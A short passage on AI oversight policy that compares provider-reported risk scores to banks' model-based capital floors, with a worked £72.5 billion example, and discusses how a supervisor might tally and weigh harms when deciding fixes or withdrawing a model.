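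Providers would also have reason to choose assumptions that improved their scores. Banks do this with their own risk models, so under the latest international rules a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be set below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. If a bank's model puts them at £60 billion and the standard method gives £100 billion, the bank has to use £72.5 billion. Mehta would publish a standard score for each AI model beside the provider's own, which would at least show where the two differed.

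A supervisor concerned with deployers could begin by counting each kind of harm separately. It would need to weigh one kind against another only when it had to decide which fault to fix first, or whether a fault was bad enough to justify withdrawing a model that many organisations needed.
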